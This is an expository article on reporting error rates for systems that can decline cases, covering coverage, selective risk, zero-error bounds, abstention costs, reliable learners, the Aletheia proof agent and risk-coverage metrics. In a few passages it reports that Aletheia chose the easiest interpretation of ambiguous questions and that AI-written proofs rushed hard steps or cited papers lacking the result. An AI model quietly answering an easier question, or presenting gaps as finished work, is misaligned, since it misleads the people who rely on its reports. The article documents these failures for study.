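# How to Report Zero Errors When a System Declines Many of Its Cases

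## What "no errors" means when a system can decline to answer

Many automated systems can decline a case. A program that reads chest X-rays can pass an image to a radiologist, a language model can reply that it does not know, and a driverless taxi can stop and call for help. Machine-learning researchers study such systems under the names *selective prediction*, *selective classification* and *classification with a reject option*. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, count two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970, among the earliest studies of the idea.

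A system is allowed to decline cases so that it can avoid those it would get wrong. But it can also reach zero errors by answering only easy cases. Even a system with no skill can do this, since zero risk is "trivially achieved" by rejecting every input, as El-Yaniv and Wiener remark. So "no errors" means little unless the reader also knows how many cases the system answered, what kind of cases they were, and what happened to the rest.

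### The terms, on one example

Two hypothetical systems receive the same 1,000 cases. System A answers 400 and gets them all right. System B answers 900 and gets 9 wrong.

*Abstention* means that the system gives no answer on a case. Returning nothing, outputting "I don't know", referring the case to a person and stopping all count as abstention. The cases on which the system abstains are its *declined cases*, 600 for A and 100 for B. *Coverage* is the share of all cases presented that the system answers, which is 40% for A and 90% for B.

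The error rate can then have either of two denominators. *Selective risk* is the share of answered cases that the system answers wrongly, which is 0 out of 400 for A and 9 out of 900, or 1%, for B. The *undetected-failure rate* is the share of all cases presented that the system answers wrongly, which is 0 for A and 0.9% for B. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls this second quantity "generalized risk" and describes the failures behind it as silent, meaning that the answer was wrong and the system let it through.

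The right denominator depends on who is asking. A patient who already has a result from the system needs the selective risk, while someone who has yet to submit a case, and does not know whether the system will answer it, needs the undetected-failure rate. Because the undetected-failure rate equals coverage times selective risk, a system can lower it just by answering fewer cases. If B withheld a random half of its 900 answers, its undetected-failure rate would fall to about 0.45%, but the remaining answers would be no more reliable than before.

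Most systems decide what to decline with a *confidence score*, which ranks cases by how likely the answer is to be right, and a *threshold*, the score below which the system abstains. The score might be the largest output of an image classifier's last layer, as in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017), or a confidence figure that a language model states with its answer. It need not be an accurate probability. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* that abstention depends on ranking right answers above wrong ones, which is different from calibration (the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy). If a model attached 0.8 to every answer and was right 80% of the time, it would be perfectly calibrated, but no threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A threshold of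 0.58 would completely separate the answers of a poorly calibrated model that gave 0.60 to every right answer and 0.55 to every wrong one.

A *forced answer* is the answer the system would have given on a declined case if its operator had made it answer. Forced answers show whether the system declined cases it would have got wrong. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (Condessa, Bioucas-Dias and Kovačević, 2015) points out that two systems can both score 100% on the cases they answer, even if one declined only cases it would have got wrong and the other also declined cases it would have got right. A's record of 400 out of 400 would look the same whether its 600 forced answers were all wrong or all right.

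### Why two single points cannot rank A and B

A made no errors and gave 400 right answers, while B gave 891. Condessa and colleagues looked for situations in which one system that can decline beats another however heavily errors and declined cases are penalized, assuming only that a declined case is never penalized more than an error. They found three such situations, in which the two systems have the same number of declined cases, right answers, or wrong answers. A and B differ on all three counts.

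Another problem is that each system's performance is reported at only one threshold. Suppose B's threshold were raised until it answered only its 400 most confident cases. If its nine errors all lie among the other 500, B also makes no errors on 400 answers, so it matches A at that coverage and can answer more if needed. If all nine lie among the top 400, B's selective risk there is 2.25%, worse than at 90% coverage, and selecting cases by its confidence score makes it less accurate. The reported figures (900 answered, 9 wrong) fit both possibilities, though not equally well under every assumption. If 400 cases were drawn at random from B's 900, they would miss all nine errors only about once in 200 draws, so a clean top 400 would be decent evidence that the score works.

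We also don't know how many errors A would make if it answered more cases. If its threshold were lowered until it answered 900 cases, the extra 500 answers might contain anywhere from zero to 500 errors.

The *risk-coverage curve* plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold moves. Coverage runs along the bottom from 0 to 100%, and selective risk runs up the side. At the strictest threshold, the system answers only its most confident case. As the threshold is relaxed, each newly answered case moves the point a little to the right. A wrong answer raises the risk, and a right answer lowers it slightly, or leaves it at zero if there have been no errors yet. At 100% coverage the system answers every case, so the height of the curve is the system's ordinary error rate. With a good confidence score, the curve stays near zero over a wide range of coverage and then rises towards the right.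 A useless score produces a flat curve, apart from some jitter at the left, where few cases are counted. The *accuracy-coverage curve* plots accuracy instead of risk, and researchers often summarize either curve by the area under it.

On this graph, A's result is a point at 40% on the horizontal axis with an error rate of zero, and B's is a point at 90% with an error rate of 1%. Many different curves could pass through each point.

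Geifman and El-Yaniv give enough points to trace a real curve. Their network sorted small photographs from a standard collection, CIFAR-10, into ten classes, and it misclassified about 6.5% of them when it had to answer every case. Its selective risk was 4.9% at 96% coverage, 2.6% at 90%, and 0.9% at 79%. These figures imply that the network would have misclassified roughly a quarter of the 21% of photographs it declined at the strictest of these thresholds. The declined photographs were therefore harder than average, but the network still withheld about three right answers for every wrong one.

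Systems with almost the same ordinary error rate can have quite different curves. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a framework from the company Scale AI for deciding whether an AI agent is fit for a given job, had 16 agent systems audit 750 clinical cases. Two of the systems were right on 72.8% and 72.5% of the cases when they worked alone. To bring the combined human and machine result up to a 76% target, one needed a person to review 39.2% of its cases and the other only 29.6%. (It was the nominally more accurate system that needed more review.)

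### What 400 answers without an error support

A system can make no errors in a sample even if its true error rate is above zero. If A's true selective risk is p and the cases are independent, the chance of 400 right answers in a row is (1 − p)^400. That chance is about 67% when p is 0.1%, about 13% when p is 0.5%, and just under 2% when p is 1%. Seeing no errors in 400 answers is therefore quite weak evidence against an error rate of one in a thousand, but fairly strong evidence against one in a hundred.

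The usual convention puts the line at the value of p for which a clean run would have a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving gives the exact 95% upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 400 this is 0.746%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3, the bound is close to 3/n, which here gives 0.75%. Statisticians call this shortcut the *rule of three*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand explained it to doctors in a 1983 article, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?" Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it for series of more than 30 patients, when surgeons were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths and even no complications.

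The n in the formula is the number of cases that the system answered and somebody checked, not the number presented. System A answered 400 of its 1,000 cases, so for a person holding one of its answers, the bound on the error rate is 0.75%. Using 1,000 instead gives 0.3%, which is a legitimate bound on A's undetected-failure rate, the share of all presented cases that get a wrong answer. But 600 of those cases avoided a wrong answer only because A declined them.

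To support a claim that selective risk is below 0.1%, a report needs about 3,000 answered and checked cases with no errors. At A's coverage, that means presenting 7,500 cases. When there are some errors, the same reasoning applies with a longer formula, which Geifman and El-Yaniv use. The bound is then the error rate at which a result this good or better would have a 5% chance of occurring. For B, with 9 errors in 900 answers, the bound is about 1.7%.

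*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) retells an example from the 1983 article. A contrast agent used in radiology causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. The first report on a new agent covers 167 patients, none of whom had a reaction. The upper bound on the new agent's risk is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the known risk of the old agent, so the report doesn't show that the new agent is safer.

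They criticise the rule because an upper bound is not a best estimate and ignores whatever people knew beforehand. If doctors had expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old, with a 95% chance of being no more than five times worse, then after 167 patients without an adverse event they should put its risk at around 0.02%. Using the bound as an estimate can also make a risk look too low. One of the three had a newborn daughter who was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The rule of three put the false-positive rate at no more than 0.023%, and using that figure in Bayes' theorem gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder. A more realistic estimate of the false-positive rate gave a 5.3% chance. The bound had overstated the test's false-positive rate and so understated the baby's risk. It is still the right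 figure to print beside a report of zero errors, because it shows the limit of what the test alone has ruled out, but a decision that depends on the error rate also needs an estimate.

### What the bound assumes

The calculation treats A's 400 answers as independent draws, but they often aren't. If they came from 100 patients with four images each, and the system tended to be right or wrong on all of a patient's images together, the evidence would be worth closer to 100 cases than 400. The bound for 100 cases is 3%. Chatrath and colleagues therefore don't count repeated runs on one task as new cases, and where cases cluster by patient, customer or site, they analyze the data by cluster.

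It also assumes that the system will meet the same mix of cases in use as in the test. Suppose 20 of the 400 came from an unusual type of scanner. Zero errors in 20 answers bounds the error rate only at 14%, so a hospital that uses only that scanner learns very little from A's perfect score. When a system can abstain, a change in the mix can also alter which cases clear the threshold, so coverage may change along with the error rate, and not necessarily in a helpful direction.

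The threshold has to be fixed before the test. Otherwise almost anyone can get zero errors by sorting the answers by confidence, finding the most confident mistake, and setting the threshold just above it. A threshold chosen this way guarantees zero errors on those cases, so the formula no longer applies. Chatrath and colleagues choose the threshold on one set of cases, freeze it, and test on another. If the system fails, any adjustment requires new test cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv do allow a search for the threshold on the same data, but the resulting bound is looser. Their method tries about ten thresholds on 1,000 cases and divides the permitted 5% chance of being misled among them, 0.5% each. With that stricter allowance, 400 answers without an error support a bound of 1.3% instead of 0.75%.

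Only answers that somebody checked count toward n. If auditors checked 100 of A's 400 answers, n is 100. If they checked all 400 but would notice only half of any errors, the bound roughly doubles, to 1.5%. An answer doesn't count as checked just because nobody complained about it.

### Counting what happens to the declined cases

A declined case does not disappear. Usually a person takes it, sometimes another system does, and they make mistakes too. *End-to-end error* is the error rate over all cases, with those mistakes included:

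end-to-end error = coverage × selective risk + (1 − coverage) × error rate on the declined cases

Chatrath and colleagues use the same formula with success rates in place of error rates. They warn that the cases handed over may be systematically harder than the rest, because the system selects them.

Suppose a specialist working without a machine would get 5% of the 1,000 cases wrong, or 50 in all. If the declined cases are of average difficulty, the specialist will also get 5% of those wrong. The overall error rate is then 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 5% = 3.0% with A and 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 5% = 1.4% with B.

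Now suppose the declined cases are harder. The specialist would err on 8% of the 600 cases A declined and 0.5% of the 400 it kept, which is 48 errors and 2 errors, still 50 in total. The 100 cases B declined are the hardest of all, and the specialist would err on 20% of them.

| Who takes the declined cases | End-to-end error with A | End-to-end error with B |
|---|---|---|
| The specialist, declined cases of average difficulty | 3.0% | 1.4% |
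| The specialist, declined cases harder than average | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| Nobody, and an unanswered case counts as a failure | 60.0% | 10.9% |

With the harder cases, A has still never been wrong, but it lowers the error rate only from 5.0% to 4.8% because it takes over work the specialist was already doing almost perfectly. It may still be worth having, since it saves 400 readings. B makes nine mistakes of its own but prevents far more.

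If the specialist had the same error rate on both sets of declined cases, A would still do better whenever that rate was below 1.8%. Declining many cases makes sense when they go to a human specialist who rarely makes mistakes.

Evaluators often assume that people's error rate on the declined cases is the same as when they work without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians, who read case descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and decided how to treat them. For each patient, an AI model scored three possible causes. In one arm of the study, it withheld the scores likely to mislead and displayed the message "the model defers to you". On decisions where scores were withheld, clinicians who saw the message missed 42% of the treatments that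 patients needed, compared with 31% for clinicians with no AI. This increase was statistically significant. Overall accuracy was 55%, compared with 62% without AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

These clinicians had ticked a box confirming that a deferral was not an opinion about the patient. Some may have treated it as one anyway, or the causes that the model did score may have distracted them from the one it left blank. The extra misses came mostly from people who had never used a decision-support tool in practice (an increase of 13 percentage points, against 2 for those who had), though that comparison was exploratory. The survey used paper cases, and results on a ward may differ, but it is enough to show that the last term in the formula needs to be measured with the abstaining system in place.

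### When declining is the right choice

How often a system ought to abstain is an old question with a clean answer, provided that someone can state the costs. Chow (1970), in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff*, described the optimum rule for rejecting a case. In the form that Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, give it, the system should abstain when the expected loss from its best answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. If an error costs 100 and an abstention costs 2, it should decline any case on which its chance of being wrong is above 2%, and answer the rest. (Benchmarks that deduct points from a language model for a wrong answer work on the same principle.)

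At the thresholds they used, the choice between A and B also depends on how bad an abstention is compared with an error. A has 600 abstentions and no errors, while B has 100 abstentions and 9 errors, so the two are equally good when an abstention is 0.018 times as bad as an error. A is therefore the better choice only if one error is worse than about 56 abstentions. The 0.018 matches the 1.8% in the previous calculation because, if we ignore the specialist's time, the harm of an abstention as a fraction of an error is the chance that the specialist gets the case wrong.

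Under Chow's rule, as long as abstaining carries a penalty, the best threshold allows answers with a small chance of error, and over enough cases some of those answers will be wrong. A system that never errs is therefore either working on a task where certainty is possible or declining cases it should answer.

It can be hard to set penalties for errors and for declined cases. Geifman and El-Yaniv give the example of an autopilot that disengages itself. Engineers often instead set a maximum selective risk and get as much coverage as it allows, or set a minimum coverage and make the risk as low as possible. Franc and colleagues proved that when the underlying probabilities are known, all three formulations lead to the same kind of strategy, which is to answer cases whose expected loss is below a threshold, decline those above it, and, where necessary, choose at random for those exactly at it.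 The formulations differ only in where they put the threshold.

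## Systems built never to be wrong: guaranteed learners and proof-writing agents

A system that gives 400 answers without an error could still have an error rate of up to 0.75%, and no finite test can lower that bound to zero. To guarantee zero errors, a designer must either prove in advance that the system cannot give a wrong answer or check every answer before releasing it.

### Right, or "I don't know"

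In 1984 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed an influential definition of learning from examples. A program sees random cases, each labeled yes or no by an unknown rule, and must produce its own rule. It succeeds if, with high probability, its rule agrees with the unknown one on all but a small fraction of future cases. Rivest and Sloan (1988) proposed a stricter standard in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*. Their learner produces a program that outputs "Yes", "No" or "I don't know", and they call the learner *reliable* if every "Yes" or "No" is correct.

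A program that always outputs "I don't know" would pass that test, so they also require the learner to be *useful*. With high probability, the program must output "I don't know" on at most a small fraction of cases. Valiant's definition instead allows a few wrong answers.

Their running example, which they say is much simplified, is the American tax definition of a dependent. It combines income, age, family relationship and a few other facts. Hardly any training set would include an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening generations have all died. A learner of Valiant's kind may misclassify her, because such cases are too rare to affect its score. A reliable learner must output "I don't know" unless its answer is guaranteed to be correct.

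To make this possible, a teacher breaks the definition into simple pieces, such as "my child or my parent", and teaches one piece at a time. For each piece, the learner keeps every candidate formula that fits the examples. The correct formula is always on this list, so when all the formulas on it give the same answer for a case, that answer is right. Later pieces build on earlier ones. To keep uncertainty about an earlier piece from causing errors in a later one, the learner discards any training example on which the earlier piece's formulas disagree.

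### Answering only where every surviving rule agrees

El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the same idea without the teacher and worked out what it costs in coverage. Their method starts from a fixed class of possible rules and has three steps:

1. Discard every rule that gets any training example wrong, and keep all the others.
2. When a new case arrives, find the answer that each surviving rule gives.
3. If the answers are all the same, output that answer. Otherwise abstain.

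If the true rule is in the class and the training labels are correct, this method never makes an error. The true rule gets every training example right, so step 1 cannot discard it. It is therefore one of the rules that must agree in step 3, so any unanimous answer is the true rule's answer. An unlucky training set can only make the method abstain more often.

The program can test each possible label without listing the rules, which may be infinite in number. It adds the new case to the training data with the label "yes", checks whether any rule in the class fits, and then does the same with "no". If both labels fit, it abstains. For linear classifiers, which divide the cases with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions, each check is a standard, fast computation.

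El-Yaniv and Wiener also proved that no method with the same guarantee can answer more cases. If a method answers a case on which two surviving rules disagree, its answer contradicts at least one of them. Both rules fit the training data, so either could be the true one, and the method cannot guarantee that its answer is right.

A one-dimensional example shows how much coverage the method gives up. Suppose the cases are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the true rule is "yes" from 0.62 upwards and "no" below. If the highest "no" in the training data is at 0.61 and the lowest "yes" is at 0.63, every cut-off between those two points fits the data. The learner therefore answers "no" up to 0.61 and "yes" from 0.63, and abstains on the 2% of cases in between.

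A gap of that size is average for 99 training points. If m random points cut the interval into m + 1 pieces, the average piece has length 1/(m + 1). The piece containing the true cut-off averages about twice that, 2/(m + 1), because a cut-off is more likely to fall in a long piece than in a short one. The gap is smaller near either end of the interval. With m = 99, the gap averages 2%, so coverage is about 98%.

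An ordinary learner with the same data would put its cut-off in the middle of the gap, answer every case, and be wrong on about 0.5% of them on average. The learner that never errs avoids those errors by declining 2% of cases, so it withholds about three right answers for every wrong one.

### When coverage collapses

The threshold example is a kind one. For any finite class of rules, El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that with probability at least 1 − δ,

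coverage ≥ 1 − (N ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

where N is the number of rules in the class, or the number of distinct possible cases if that is smaller. With 1,000 rules, 10,000 training examples and δ set at 5%, the guaranteed coverage is 93%. With fewer than about 700 examples the formula guarantees nothing.

An ordinary learner that answers every case needs far less data, because its error bound depends on the logarithm of the number of rules. With the same 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, its error rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. It only has to eliminate the rules that are badly wrong, whereas the learner that never errs has to eliminate nearly all the wrong ones, because it declines a case if even one remaining rule disagrees with the others. El-Yaniv and Wiener also found cases where the share declined does grow in proportion to the number of rules, so a better proof would not close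 this gap.

Infinite classes can be much worse. In one of their examples, coverage is exactly zero however many training points there are. The rules are all the straight lines that divide a plane into a "yes" side and a "no" side. The cases lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, like the parentheses in ")(", and the true line runs between them. Because the arcs bulge, a new case that falls between two training points on one arc sticks out beyond the straight segment joining them. One line can pass just in front of the new case and another just behind it. Both lines classify every training point correctly but disagree on the new case, so the learner has to abstain. The same is true of every other new case. An ordinary learner would do well here, because given enough examples, almost any line that separates the training points gets nearly all new cases right.

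The arcs are a worst case. If the data come from a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) clouds, the coverage of a linear classifier approaches 100% as the training set grows. But the bound on the share of cases declined contains the factor (log m)^(d²)/m, where m is the number of training examples and d is the number of measurements per case. With ten measurements, and ignoring constants, the bound becomes informative only when m has about 280 digits. Actual coverage may be far better than the bound, but the bound gives no basis for promising that in advance.

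### Wrong labels and new cases

The guarantee also depends on the training labels. In the threshold example, suppose there are training points at 0.60, 0.61 and 0.63, and somebody labels the one at 0.61 "yes" by mistake. The surviving cut-offs lie between 0.60 and 0.61, so the learner has discarded the true rule. It gives a unanimous, wrong "yes" to every case from 0.61 up to 0.62. A mistake far from the cut-off would be easier to notice, because if the point at 0.30 had the label "yes", no cut-off would fit the data.

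Problems often arise even when the data contain no clerical errors. Two patients with identical measurements may have different outcomes, and then no rule based on those measurements can be right about both. El-Yaniv and Wiener accept that "perfect learning" makes little sense in this setting. The true rule may also be missing from the class of rules the learner considers. If the right answer changed back to "no" above 0.995 and no training point lay that high, every cut-off that fit the training data would give the wrong answer there.

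If the mix of cases changes but the true cut-off stays at 0.62, unanimous answers are still right, but coverage can fall. If all the new cases lie between 0.61 and 0.63, coverage drops from 98% to zero. A change in the rule itself is worse. If the cut-off moves to 0.70, the learner wrongly answers "yes" to everything from 0.63 to 0.70.

### Guarantees that allow some error

Nobody can write down a class of rules that is sure to contain the true rule for recognising photographs, so in 2017 Geifman and El-Yaniv settled for a weaker guarantee, which limits the error rate but doesn't bring it to zero. On ImageNet, a large standard photograph collection, they guaranteed a top-5 error of 2% with 99.9% probability, at almost 60% coverage. A top-5 error occurs when the correct label is not among the network's five best guesses.

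The 99.9% describes the procedure, which sets the threshold using a random sample of labelled photographs. If someone repeated it many times with fresh samples, the true error rate among answered photographs would exceed 2% in at most one repetition in a thousand. The 2% limit still allows about one wrong answer in fifty, and any given answer could be one of them. The procedure also cannot certify an error rate of zero. For the smaller CIFAR-10 collection, which supplied about 5,000 photographs for setting the threshold, the bound would have been about 0.19% even if the network had answered all of them correctly.

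The guaranteed bound holds however the confidence score is computed, but a bad score can leave very few cases above the threshold.

Chemists can now use the same procedure to identify molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026), in *When should we trust the annotation?*, let the user set a tolerable error rate and a confidence level. The procedure then looks for the threshold with the highest coverage that meets both. They warn against choosing the threshold at which errors on a held-out sample just match the target, because the sample may have been lucky and the true error rate higher. Like the zero-error bound, the guarantee assumes that the mix of cases stays the same, so it may no longer hold if a laboratory changes its instrument. The unanimity method doesn't have this weakness, because its answers stay correct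 under a new mix of cases.

*Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* (Casacuberta and Kanade, 2025) extends another approach that does not require a perfect rule. It compares the learner with pairs of imperfect rules from a given class. One rule in each pair never gives a false "yes" and the other never gives a false "no". The pair answers where its two rules agree and abstains elsewhere. The learner is guaranteed to give wrong answers on at most a small fraction ε of all cases, and to abstain at most ε more often than the best such pair. Because the first guarantee limits wrong answers as a share of all cases (the undetected-failure rate), the error rate among the answers given can be much higher than ε when coverage is low.

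Coming close to the best pair may also be worth little. If every kind of case is noisy, the only rule with no false "yes" always answers "no", and the only rule with no false "no" always answers "yes". The two rules never agree, so the best pair abstains on every case.

Casacuberta and Kanade add guarantees for subgroups, which may overlap. For each group the designer names, the abstention rate must be close to the best the class allows for that group. Without this condition, a system could keep its overall error rate low by declining most cases from one group of people.

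### Checking each proof with another model

Mathematics allows a different approach, because a proof can be checked after it is written. Aletheia, a research agent from Google DeepMind, writes and checks proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes its three parts, all built on the company's Gemini models. A Generator writes a candidate proof, a Verifier looks for flaws, and a Reviser tries to repair them. The cycle repeats until the Verifier approves a proof. If the agent reaches a preset limit first, it returns no solution. The team found that a model could spot flaws in a finished proof that it had missed while writing it.

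Aletheia's accuracy is reported alongside the share of problems it answered. On 30 Olympiad-level problems, it returned 29 solutions, which scored 98.3%. Its score over all 30 was 95.1%. On a harder set of PhD-level exercises, it returned solutions to fewer than 60%, and more than 82% of those solutions were correct. Together, these two figures imply that it gave wrong answers to fewer than 11% of the exercises.

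The results were much worse on open problems. In December 2025 the team ran an earlier version of Aletheia on 700 questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as unsolved. It returned 212 candidate solutions, a coverage of 30%. Of the 200 that experts could grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed, 50 were valid but answered a question Erdős had not meant to ask, and 13 correctly answered the intended question.

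The base model was weaker than the one in the January tests, which explains some of the difference. The mix of problems probably mattered too. When a problem is too hard for the Generator, every proof it writes is flawed, and the Verifier has many chances to approve one by mistake. Suppose it wrongly approves one flawed proof in 20, independently each time. After 20 flawed attempts at the same problem, the chance that it has approved at least one is 64%. So even if a checker works well on problems the agent can usually solve, most of the proofs it approves may be wrong on problems the agent usually can't solve.

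### Six answers out of ten on FirstProof

FirstProof, a public challenge in February 2026, posed ten questions that had come up in mathematicians' own research and whose proofs they had not yet published. Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, report that Aletheia solved six and returned no solution for the other four, either outputting "No solution found" or running out of time. On the face of it, this is a selective risk of zero at 60% coverage.

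That result combines two versions of the agent, which used different base models:

| Problems | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 9 and 10 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misread the question |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to 5 of 7 experts |
| 1, 3, 4 and 6 | No answer | No answer |

Agent A was wrong on two of its six answers and agent B on one of six. The error count fell to zero only after people chose the better answer to each problem, and the team acknowledges that this choice drew on its own expertise. A mathematician who had only one of the agents and didn't know which answers to trust would have faced a selective risk of 33% or 17%. Even without that selection, six correct answers out of six would be compatible with a true error rate as high as 39%.

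A Gemini model also reviewed each candidate against the challenge's standards before the experts saw any of them. It rejected agent B's attempt at problem 3 but passed all three answers that the experts later rejected, including one that it had first revised.

Aletheia's record was either six out of six or five out of six, depending on how much detail a proof needs. At least two academic mathematicians judged each problem, some of them partially affiliated with Google, and "correct" meant publishable after minor revisions. They were unanimous about the chosen answer to every problem except number 8. None of the seven experts who judged that answer found an error in the argument, but most thought some steps were vague, and two considered the proof incomplete. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) explains that the challenge's organisers didn't grade the first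 batch, so they did not settle the question.

Some press coverage left out the abstentions. InfoQ (2026) wrote that experts had approved "6 of the 10 proposed solutions", but Aletheia had proposed solutions to only six problems. The wording makes the four abstentions look like failed proofs.

In their FirstProof report, Feng and colleagues say that expert time for verification is scarce, and they suspect that many researchers would accept fewer solutions in return for more reliable ones. A plausible but wrong proof can take an expert days to refute, whereas if Aletheia returns nothing, the mathematician loses only the cost of the computation.

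The second FirstProof batch gives an idea of that workload. Abouzaid and colleagues ran four AI systems themselves on ten new problems, asking each for ten solutions. One solution was missing because of a technical fault, and they sent each of the other 39 to at least two specialist referees. For seven of the ten problems, at least one solution passed. No system made substantial progress on problem 4, but the referees still had to read the solutions to it. They often found that a proof was meticulous on the routine parts but rushed the hardest step, sometimes by citing a paper that did not contain the result.

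A stricter checker would catch more of these errors, but it would also reject more good proofs. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an AI checker that examined Aletheia's two answers to problem 7 and, in three runs, failed to approve the valid one. The checker could not get past unstated conventions, such as the assumption among specialists working on that problem that certain groups are linear, which is not true in general. Used as a filter, it would have turned a correct answer into an abstention.

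### Proofs that a computer checks line by line

Lean, a programming language for mathematics, replaces the fallible reviewer with a small core program. The author, human or machine, writes both the theorem and its proof in Lean's formal notation, and the core program checks that every step follows logically from the axioms. It rejects flawed attempts, however many there are. Unless the program has a bug or the proof uses an unwarranted extra axiom, an accepted proof with no placeholders proves the formal statement. A system that releases only such proofs has essentially no selective risk, and all its failures are missing answers.

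Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. Its ordinary subtraction on natural numbers, for example, stops at zero, so 3 − 5 = 0 is a theorem. A carelessly translated conjecture may become provable because of a convention like this, or because its assumptions contradict each other, in which case every conclusion follows.

The 50 valid but unintended proofs from the Erdős run suggest how serious this could be, although Aletheia wrote them in prose. If somebody had translated the same misreadings into Lean along with their proofs, all 50 would have passed. A report could then have announced 63 verified proofs and no errors, with only 13 of them answering the question that Erdős asked. (Nine of those 13 answers turned out to be in the literature already, and a check in Lean wouldn't reveal that either.)

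Such misreadings are systematic. Feng and colleagues observed in *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* that when a question was ambiguous, Aletheia tended to choose the interpretation that was easiest to answer, even where an expert would see at once that nobody had intended it. Letting the same system write both the formal statement and the proof is therefore risky. Someone who knows the subject has to read the statement and the definitions it relies on, though this is usually much less work than refereeing the whole proof.

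## Comparing classifiers that abstain at different rates

An image classifier has no checker like Lean, so it relies on its confidence score to separate right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often compare a dozen or more such scores at once and want a single number to summarize each score's risk-coverage curve, but they disagree about which number to use.

### Two ways to average over all thresholds

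The usual choice is the *area under the risk-coverage curve* (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all coverage levels, from one answered case up to all of them. In 2025 Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, still called it the "foremost evaluation metric" for systems that abstain. Traub and colleagues had proposed an alternative the year before, the *area under the generalized risk-coverage curve* (AUGRC), which averages the undetected-failure rate instead. Lower is better for both. Declining more cases lowers the undetected-failure rate at a single threshold, but it doesn't lower AUGRC, because the average covers every threshold.

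Suppose a classifier gets one of ten cases wrong, and the wrong answer has confidence rank k, where rank 1 is the most confident. As long as the classifier answers fewer than k cases, it makes no errors. Once it answers i cases, with i at least k, its selective risk is 1/i and its undetected-failure rate is 1/10. Averaging over the ten coverage levels gives

AURC = (1/10) × (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/10)

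AUGRC = (11 − k)/100

| Confidence rank of the error | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (most confident) | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 10 (least confident) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Moving an error down one rank always lowers AUGRC by 0.01. The same move lowers AURC by 0.10 from first to second, but by only about 0.01 from ninth to tenth. In AURC, an error ranked first counts as one wrong out of one, then one out of two, then one out of three, and these large fractions dominate the average.

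The imbalance grows with the size of the test set. Zhou and colleagues showed that AURC is equivalent to a weighted error rate. In a large test set, the weight on an error is close to ln(1/c), where c is the share of cases ranked at or above it. An error 0.1% of the way down the ranking therefore counts about ten times as much as one halfway down, compared with twice as much under AUGRC.

AURC's heavier weight on confident errors can make a worse classifier look better, though one could defend it because people are most likely to act on confident answers. Suppose classifier P makes two errors in ten cases, at ranks 1 and 10, and classifier Q makes three, at ranks 4, 5 and 6. Q is less accurate, and its confidence score is worse too. If we pick one of its right answers and one of its wrong answers at random, the right one ranks higher 43% of the time, against 50% for P. Yet Q has the better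 AURC (0.26 against 0.30), although its AUGRC is worse (0.18 against 0.11).

### Five requirements and a benchmark

Traub and colleagues built a similar example with 20 cases and concluded that AURC is unsuitable for ranking methods. They set out five requirements for a one-number score:

- *Task alignment:* it reflects both the classifier's accuracy and how well the confidence score ranks its answers.
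- *Monotonicity:* if either of those improves while the other stays the same, the number improves.
- *Ranking interpretability:* it judges a ranking by how many swaps separate it from the ideal one, with every right answer above every wrong one.
- *Flexible confidence scores:* it works with any confidence score, including one that comes from outside the classifier.
- *Flexible error measures:* it works with measures other than plain right and wrong, such as those that give rare classes more weight.

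AURC fails on monotonicity and ranking interpretability, while AUGRC meets all five. The reason is visible in a formula they derive, where a is the accuracy and r is the chance that a random right answer ranks above a random wrong one:

AUGRC = (1 − r) × a × (1 − a) + ½ (1 − a)²

Raising either a or r always lowers the result.

The formula also implies that AUGRC puts two confidence scores from the same classifier in the same order as r does, because a is the same for both. For this reason, *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of abstention on rare diseases, does not treat AUGRC as an independent check on its comparisons. The value of AUGRC also depends on the method of calculation. For an error ranked first, adding up the ten values as above gives 0.10, while joining the points of the curve with straight lines gives 0.095. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (2026) warns that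 this choice can change the outcome of a comparison, so a report should say which method it used.

Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, using both AURC and AUGRC. On five of the six, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three. They resampled each test set 500 times and found both sets of rankings stable, so chance is unlikely to explain the changes. Nearly every score kept its rank on a dataset of wildlife-camera pictures, but one score fell from fifth to ninth on the BREEDS dataset. These results show that the choice of metric matters, but the case for AUGRC still has to rest on the requirements.

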